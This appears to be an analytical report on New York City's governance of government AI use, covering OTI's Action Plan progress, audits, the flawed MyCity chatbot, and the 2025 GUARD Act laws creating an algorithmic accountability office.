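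Some testing had started by May 2025, when OTI changed a term in the typology to reflect feedback from an AI risk assessment. By October 2025 it had drafted a taxonomy of AI risks, a policy on assessing them, and processes for reviewing projects and monitoring risks. It had piloted these with "several agency AI projects," so the status of monitoring (1.8) changed from "to come" to "in progress." The report does not name the projects or describe the pilots' results.

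OTI wrote at the time that it expected to publish its new and updated policy documents "imminently." By the end of December it had released the revised principles, the revised generative AI guidance, the typology and the public engagement guidance. It does not appear to have published any of the four risk documents. The revised principles list related city policies and processes, but no AI risk policy is among them. In April 2026 the risk assessment process was still in development, according to a state audit reported by Smart Cities Dive.

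OTI met both deadlines as written, since it had promised only to begin the work. Piloting was also sensible, because a badly designed review could delay useful tools and miss dangerous ones, and OTI would learn more from real projects than from drafting alone. The results would have been easier to judge if OTI had published the drafts, or at least a summary of the pilots.

AI projects still get some review in the meantime. The processes OTI lists in its principles include a cloud review and a software security check, and agencies can carry out privacy impact assessments. These mainly address security and privacy, so they are a poor substitute for checking whether a model is accurate or treats groups differently. Agencies reported 86 algorithmic tools in 2025.

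### Procurement

OTI finished the preparatory work on procurement. It assessed what help agencies needed with AI contracts (6.1), supported pilots of AI tools (6.3) and explored new contracts (6.5). It had not finished the two actions that would have given agencies something to use when buying or choosing a tool.

The directory of AI tools the city had already bought, with guidance on using them (6.2), was due on October 16, 2024. In the progress report published that day, OTI changed the commitment from "complete" within 12 months to "initiate" within 12 months. It described the change as an opportunity to analyze how agencies buy AI and learn from their experience. Exactly a year later, OTI made the same change from "complete" to "initiate" for the procurement standards (6.4), which were due that day. Its work on the standards up to then had consisted of research and planning.

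OTI disclosed both changes, and the Action Plan allowed for revisions. The changes did not affect the headline totals, because OTI had begun both actions and counted them as "in progress," but they reduced the number of missed deadlines. After two years, OTI had missed four of its 17 completion deadlines under the original wording and two of 15 under the revised wording.

Because the standards were delayed, agencies that bought AI tools in 2024 or 2025 had to decide for themselves what to require on accuracy, bias or explainability. An agency that left out a requirement may have to wait until the contract comes up for renewal to add it.

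### The missed deadlines and OTI's reasons

| Unfinished action | Original deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 Guidance on public engagement | October 2024 | Issued in December 2025 |
| 5.3 Roles of OTI and agencies in AI projects | October 2024 | Still in progress in October 2025 |
| 6.2 Directory of procured tools | October 2024 | Changed to "initiate" in October 2024 |
| 6.4 Procurement standards | October 2025 | Changed to "initiate" in October 2025 |

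Action 5.3 has attracted little attention, but it affects the others. It called for OTI to define who does what in a project, including who writes the budget, tests a vendor's product and deals with risks. A risk assessment is of limited use if nobody knows who should fix the problems it finds. OTI did not change the deadline for this action or for 3.4, and neither progress report comments on the delays.

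OTI's main explanation for revising the plan was that AI keeps changing, and in 2025 it cited the field's rapid growth and new products such as AI agents. This is a reasonable argument about the procurement standards, since terms written for a 2023 chatbot might not suit software that acts on its own. It is less convincing for the directory of purchased tools, because new products would make the list longer and require updates but would not prevent OTI from publishing a first version to agencies.

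The 2024 report also lists unpredictable costs, shrinking budgets for innovation and insufficient staff expertise as general obstacles to using AI in city government, but it does not link them to any particular delay. They may well have contributed to delays, given that the plan came without a budget. By October 2025 OTI had not started action 5.5, which included analyzing its own staffing and budget needs.

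## How did auditors, the Council and advocates judge it?

In February 2023, before the Action Plan, an audit by New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. His follow-up in August 2026, almost three years after the plan, found that OTI had only partly fixed the problem. Between the two audits, a city chatbot gave business owners unlawful advice, and the City Council decided that voluntary guidance was not enough.

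### The state audits

The first audit covered January 2019 to November 2022, so most of it concerned the de Blasio administration. Auditors examined the child welfare agency (ACS), the Police Department, the Department of Education and the Department of Buildings. None of the four had a formal policy for tracking what its tools were supposed to do or what resulted from using them, according to City & State's *State comptroller*.

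The problems differed by agency. The police told auditors that NIST had evaluated their facial recognition tool, but auditors saw no evidence that the department had reviewed the evaluation or decided how accurate the tool needed to be. The Department of Buildings said it used no AI itself, but it allowed the facade inspectors it approves to use AI. It did not think overseeing this was its job, and it kept no record of the tools they used. ACS did best. It was the only agency that kept detailed records, and it showed auditors that it took steps to address possible bias in its models.

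Auditors also found gaps in the city's public list. Agencies reported 23 tools for 2020, but the city published only 16. Some of the missing tools belonged to the Department of Probation, and the city told auditors that it did not need to disclose them. The Department of Education had not reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personalized lesson plans. De Blasio's 2019 order called for fair-use policies and a complaints procedure, but the city produced neither in the 25 months the order was in force.

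City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration, and that bringing the technology offices together under OTI put the city in a strong position. Albert Fox Cahn, then head of the privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (STOP), went further than the auditors, telling City & State that the city's AI had been discriminating against communities of color for years. The audit findings City & State reported were about missing controls, which make discrimination harder to detect but do not prove that it occurred.

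DiNapoli made three recommendations: adopt a unified AI framework, identify gaps in policy, and put policies in place to close them. In a follow-up report on August 27, 2026, his office rated all three "partially implemented," as Smart Cities Dive reported. The auditors assessed progress as of April.

They credited OTI with developing definitions of AI, issuing preliminary guidance on generative AI, convening the Steering Committee and starting a risk assessment process. But they found that OTI had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools, created procedures to ensure data quality, arranged to monitor accuracy and bias, or defined acceptable use. They also found that agencies still did not agree on what counts as AI, even though OTI had published a new definition and typology in December 2025.

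Much of the criticism was that the system was voluntary. Agencies took part in risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis," according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, and the city relied on them to declare their own tools. An agency could therefore decline an assessment of a weak tool, or leave a tool off the list because it misread the reporting rules. DiNapoli added that the city still lacked a complete inventory, consistent citywide standards and a formal process for public concerns.

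OTI spokesperson Ray Legendre said the office was reviewing the recommendations and that its March 2026 report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. This does not answer the criticism, since a longer list can still be incomplete. DiNapoli had reported a year earlier that New York State did not have an effective AI governance framework for its own agencies either.

### The MyCity chatbot

Adams announced the MyCity chatbot alongside the Action Plan. The chatbot, part of the MyCity online portal for city services, was meant to answer business owners' questions about city rules. OTI had launched it in September 2023, a month before publishing the plan, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The city comptroller is a separate official from DiNapoli.

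In 2024 reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, a local news organization, tested the chatbot and found that it gave unlawful advice, including that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants with federal housing vouchers, and shops could turn away cash. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Adams defended the chatbot and promised to fix its problems and build "the best chatbot system on the globe," according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

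In March 2025 OTI expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general. The city comptroller's auditors later found that it still gave different answers to identical questions. The chatbot could not answer "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but gave a detailed reply when the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. They warned that such sensitivity to wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

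OTI and the auditors disagreed about how often the chatbot was wrong:

| Measure | OTI | City comptroller |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 95 percent, as a share of prompts recorded | 84.8 to 92.7 percent in August 2025, as a share of questions asked |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25 percent of all responses | 71 percent of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August 2025 |

Neither feedback figure measures quality well. OTI's figure counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied, while the comptroller's comes from a small group who chose to respond and may have been unusually annoyed. The accuracy figures are more useful. Even by the comptroller's highest figure, about one question in 14 did not get an accurate answer, which is a high rate for a service people might rely on to follow the law.

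The comptroller recommended structured testing to find the chatbot's flaws. OTI disagreed, saying it already did such testing, but its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The auditors said the summary was too brief to show whether OTI had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

In January 2026, the month he took office, Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4. His figure is close to the nearly $600,000 the city reportedly spent building the chatbot's foundations, and the cost of running it was unclear, so taking it down may have saved less than his figure suggests.

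Most of the Action Plan's safeguards did not exist when the chatbot launched, so the launch is not a fair test of the plan. OTI issued its principles and generative AI guidance about six months later, and its risk assessment was still unfinished when the city shut the chatbot down. The expansion in March 2025 reflects worse on the plan, because by then OTI had published a principle on validity and reliability, and the chatbot's errors had been public for about a year. OTI both wrote the principles and ran the chatbot, and the plan gave no other office the authority to stop it. The chatbot closed because a member of Mamdani's transition team had read the press coverage and suggested closing it to save money.

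### Guidance or law?

The Council's technology committee debated alternatives to voluntary guidance on October 28, 2024, at a hearing on four bills. Gutiérrez, the committee's chair, asked Foard what would happen to an agency that did not follow the city's AI principles. Foard could not point to a specific enforcement mechanism, according to the summary in citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Technology* (2024). He said the principles were meant to guide later policies and the risk assessment process, and argued that the Action Plan covered too many kinds of activity to have a single means of enforcement.

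OTI objected to the bill for a new oversight office. Foard testified that the plan already dealt with bias and discrimination, and that the bill could unintentionally dismantle work under way. He also said the office might duplicate the work of the city's Commission on Human Rights, as citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024) records.

The concern about disrupting existing work was reasonable in 2024, when OTI was still developing its review process, but it became less persuasive the longer that process remained unfinished. The overlap with the Commission on Human Rights was limited. The commission can investigate discrimination complaints, but people are unlikely to complain about an algorithm if they don't know an agency used one. The proposed office would also assess tools before agencies started using them.

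Gutiérrez later called the plan "words on a page," criticizing its lack of force. The New York City Council made the same criticism in a November 2025 announcement, noting that agencies could choose whether to adopt the plan's principles and guidance. It also argued that a lack of support had sometimes left agencies unable to deploy tools at all. On this view, clear rules could help agencies adopt AI as well as restrain them.

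Legendre responded that OTI's expert panel, guidance and listening sessions were "real-world, substantive actions," according to City & State. He was right that OTI had done more than write a plan, and the Council overstated its case when it said OTI had failed to build any guardrails. The city had mandatory cybersecurity and privacy policies, for example. But none of the steps Legendre listed required an agency to change or withdraw a tool, which was Gutiérrez's main complaint.

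### The GUARD Act

The Council passed the three bills of the GUARD Act unanimously on November 25, 2025. It had changed all three since the hearing:

| Bill and sponsor | Proposal in 2024 | Version passed in 2025 | Local law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Int. 199-A, Gutiérrez | An Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity to study tools for bias and take complaints | An Office of Algorithmic Accountability that can also carry out corrective action | 188 of 2025 |
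| Int. 926-A, Julie Menin | Rules on responsible use, written by OTI | Basic compliance standards, set by the new office | 193 of 2025 |
| Int. 1024-A, Gutiérrez | A central list of AI tools approved for agencies | A public list of AI systems the new office has assessed before deployment | 195 of 2025 |

The law numbers come from intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* (2025). In New York City, a bill becomes law if the mayor signs it or takes no action within 30 days. The three bills' law numbers are in the same sequence as those of other bills passed that day, which suggests that Adams let the whole group become law without signing it.

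**Int. 199-A** creates the office. Its staff must analyze the tools agencies use and assess the risks of new ones before deployment. They must also run a public platform for questions and comments about particular tools, set up a complaints procedure, and send the mayor and the Council a summary of their assessments, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). De Blasio had promised a complaints procedure in his 2019 order, but the Action Plan left it out.

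The power to carry out corrective action is the most important addition to the 2024 version. If that power lets the office order an agency to change a tool or stop using it, it goes well beyond anything in the Action Plan. If the office can only make recommendations, its role will be closer to the advice OTI already gives.

The office is unlikely to be independent of the mayor, although the Council describes it as independent. Under the 2024 version, New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, the city's technology commissioner would have set up the office and the mayor would have appointed its director. The mayor also proposes the city budget that pays for the office's staff. A director might therefore find it hard to challenge a tool that City Hall favored, as Adams favored the chatbot.

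The 2024 version also used Local Law 35's definition of an algorithmic tool, which exempts basic software such as calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets. It also exempts tools used only for internal management if they do not materially affect the public. These exemptions keep the office from spending time on trivial software, but they could lead to the same disagreements over what counts as an algorithmic tool that have affected the annual inventory.

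**Int. 926-A** requires the office to set standards for agencies that develop, buy or use what the New York City Council calls "public-impacting" AI. The standards must cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. They would fill much of the gap left by OTI's unfinished procurement standards but, unlike those, would be binding on agencies.

The public list under **Int. 1024-A** covers only AI systems that the office has assessed before deployment, although StateScoop described it as a list of every AI tool the city uses. The ACS tool that selects child welfare investigations has been in use since 2018, so it might never appear on the list, but the office could still analyze it under Int. 199-A. Because the bill's wording changed from "approved" to "assessed", a system's presence on the list will not necessarily mean that the office found it safe.

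The package did not include the fourth bill from the 2024 hearing, which would have made agencies report how algorithmic tools affect city employees. In December 2025 the Council passed a bill requiring a one-time study of those effects. Mamdani returned it unsigned on January 20, 2026, according to the certified text (New York City Council, 2026), and it became Local Law 25 of 2026.

### Would the new laws work?

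Some advocates thought the bills were too vague. Darío Maestro, a senior legal fellow at STOP, called them a strong foundation but said they did not specify standards for using AI or criteria for auditors to apply. City & State reports only that he made these remarks at a Council meeting in October. He testified at the October 2024 hearing, so he was probably discussing earlier versions of the bills.

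The final package only partly addresses his point. The Council named the subjects the standards must cover but left their content to the new office. It may be sensible to keep technical details out of a law, since they go out of date quickly and a chatbot needs a different test from a model that ranks child welfare cases. But agencies will have nothing definite to comply with until the office writes the standards, and it could write weak ones.

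John Paul Farmer, chief technology officer under de Blasio, was more concerned about speed. He asked whether City Hall would empower the office and include it in important decisions, and whether its reviews would be quick enough for agencies' needs. He also wanted agencies to be able to test tools in a controlled setting, especially for low-risk uses.

The city's figures suggest that Farmer had reason to worry. Agencies reported 28 tools first used in 2025. At that rate, the office would have to assess a new tool about every two weeks, while also writing standards, handling complaints and examining dozens of tools already in use. The office could save a lot of time by reviewing captioning and similar office software briefly and concentrating on tools that affect people's liberty, benefits or families.

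Gutiérrez also worried about capacity. "Without real staff, oversight becomes a slogan," she said after the vote. Her office drafted a memo for Mamdani's transition team to keep the work from stalling.

### The Mamdani administration

The law required the city to create the office by June 2026, and OTI confirmed that deadline to the Council in March. The city budget included $1.4 million for six new employees, but in July there was no sign that the office existed, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*. City Hall said in July that the work was moving ahead. It had announced nothing further by the end of August and does not appear to have announced the office's opening by early December.

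Because of the delay, the city still lacks most of what DiNapoli's auditors found missing in April. City Hall has not publicly explained the delay, and it declined to give details of its progress on any of the three laws. A new administration may need time to find a suitable director, and a rushed start could produce poor standards.

Mamdani's appointments suggest he takes the issue seriously. His senior adviser on technology is Rashida Richardson, a civil rights lawyer who compiled the 2019 history of the city's failed task force. After speaking to Richardson and Lisa Gelobter, the new chief technology officer, Gutiérrez said she felt the city was "in a better position." She said Gelobter seemed "genuinely excited about guardrails."

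The administration's policy is less clear. A City Hall spokesperson said it would use AI "only where it demonstrably improves life for New Yorkers," and not at the expense of workers, the environment or civil rights. This is a stricter test than Adams set, but City Hall has not explained how agencies should apply it. Existing uses have largely continued, and the Department of Transportation is expanding a pilot of AI-powered traffic sensors. City Hall and OTI did not respond when City & State asked whether the administration had found any inappropriate uses of AI besides the chatbot.

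By the end of August, OTI had not published its own vision for AI under Mamdani or new guidance for agencies, and it was unclear whether the administration would keep using the Action Plan. The administration's clearest change was a program to hire technologists to build tools for the city and reduce its reliance on outside vendors. This could make tools easier to inspect, though the chatbot shows that OTI's direct involvement does not guarantee quality.

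Mamdani has faced the most pressure over AI in schools. Parent groups, teachers and a bipartisan majority of Council members called for a moratorium on AI tools in public schools after a backlash against the Department of Education's draft guidance. Mamdani and his schools chancellor did not agree to a full moratorium, but they postponed the final guidance, which had been due in June. They had still not released it at the end of August, less than two weeks before classes began.

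In September Mamdani called AI "incredibly alarming" but was not specific about what the city could do, according to *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (Edwards, 2026). On the same day, Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, published a report calling for guardrails on AI. It focused mainly on transparency, privacy and public education, according to BKReader's *NYC Public Advocate Releases Report on AI Governance*.

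Public Advocate Williams's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) credits the Action Plan with helping to make New York a leading market for AI. That is generous, since the plan dealt only with the city government's own use. His discussion of risk is more relevant to the new office. He argues that sorting AI into types, such as traditional and generative, misses some of the most important concerns. He uses NIST's definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of an event with the severity of its consequences, but OTI's typology measures neither likelihood nor severity.
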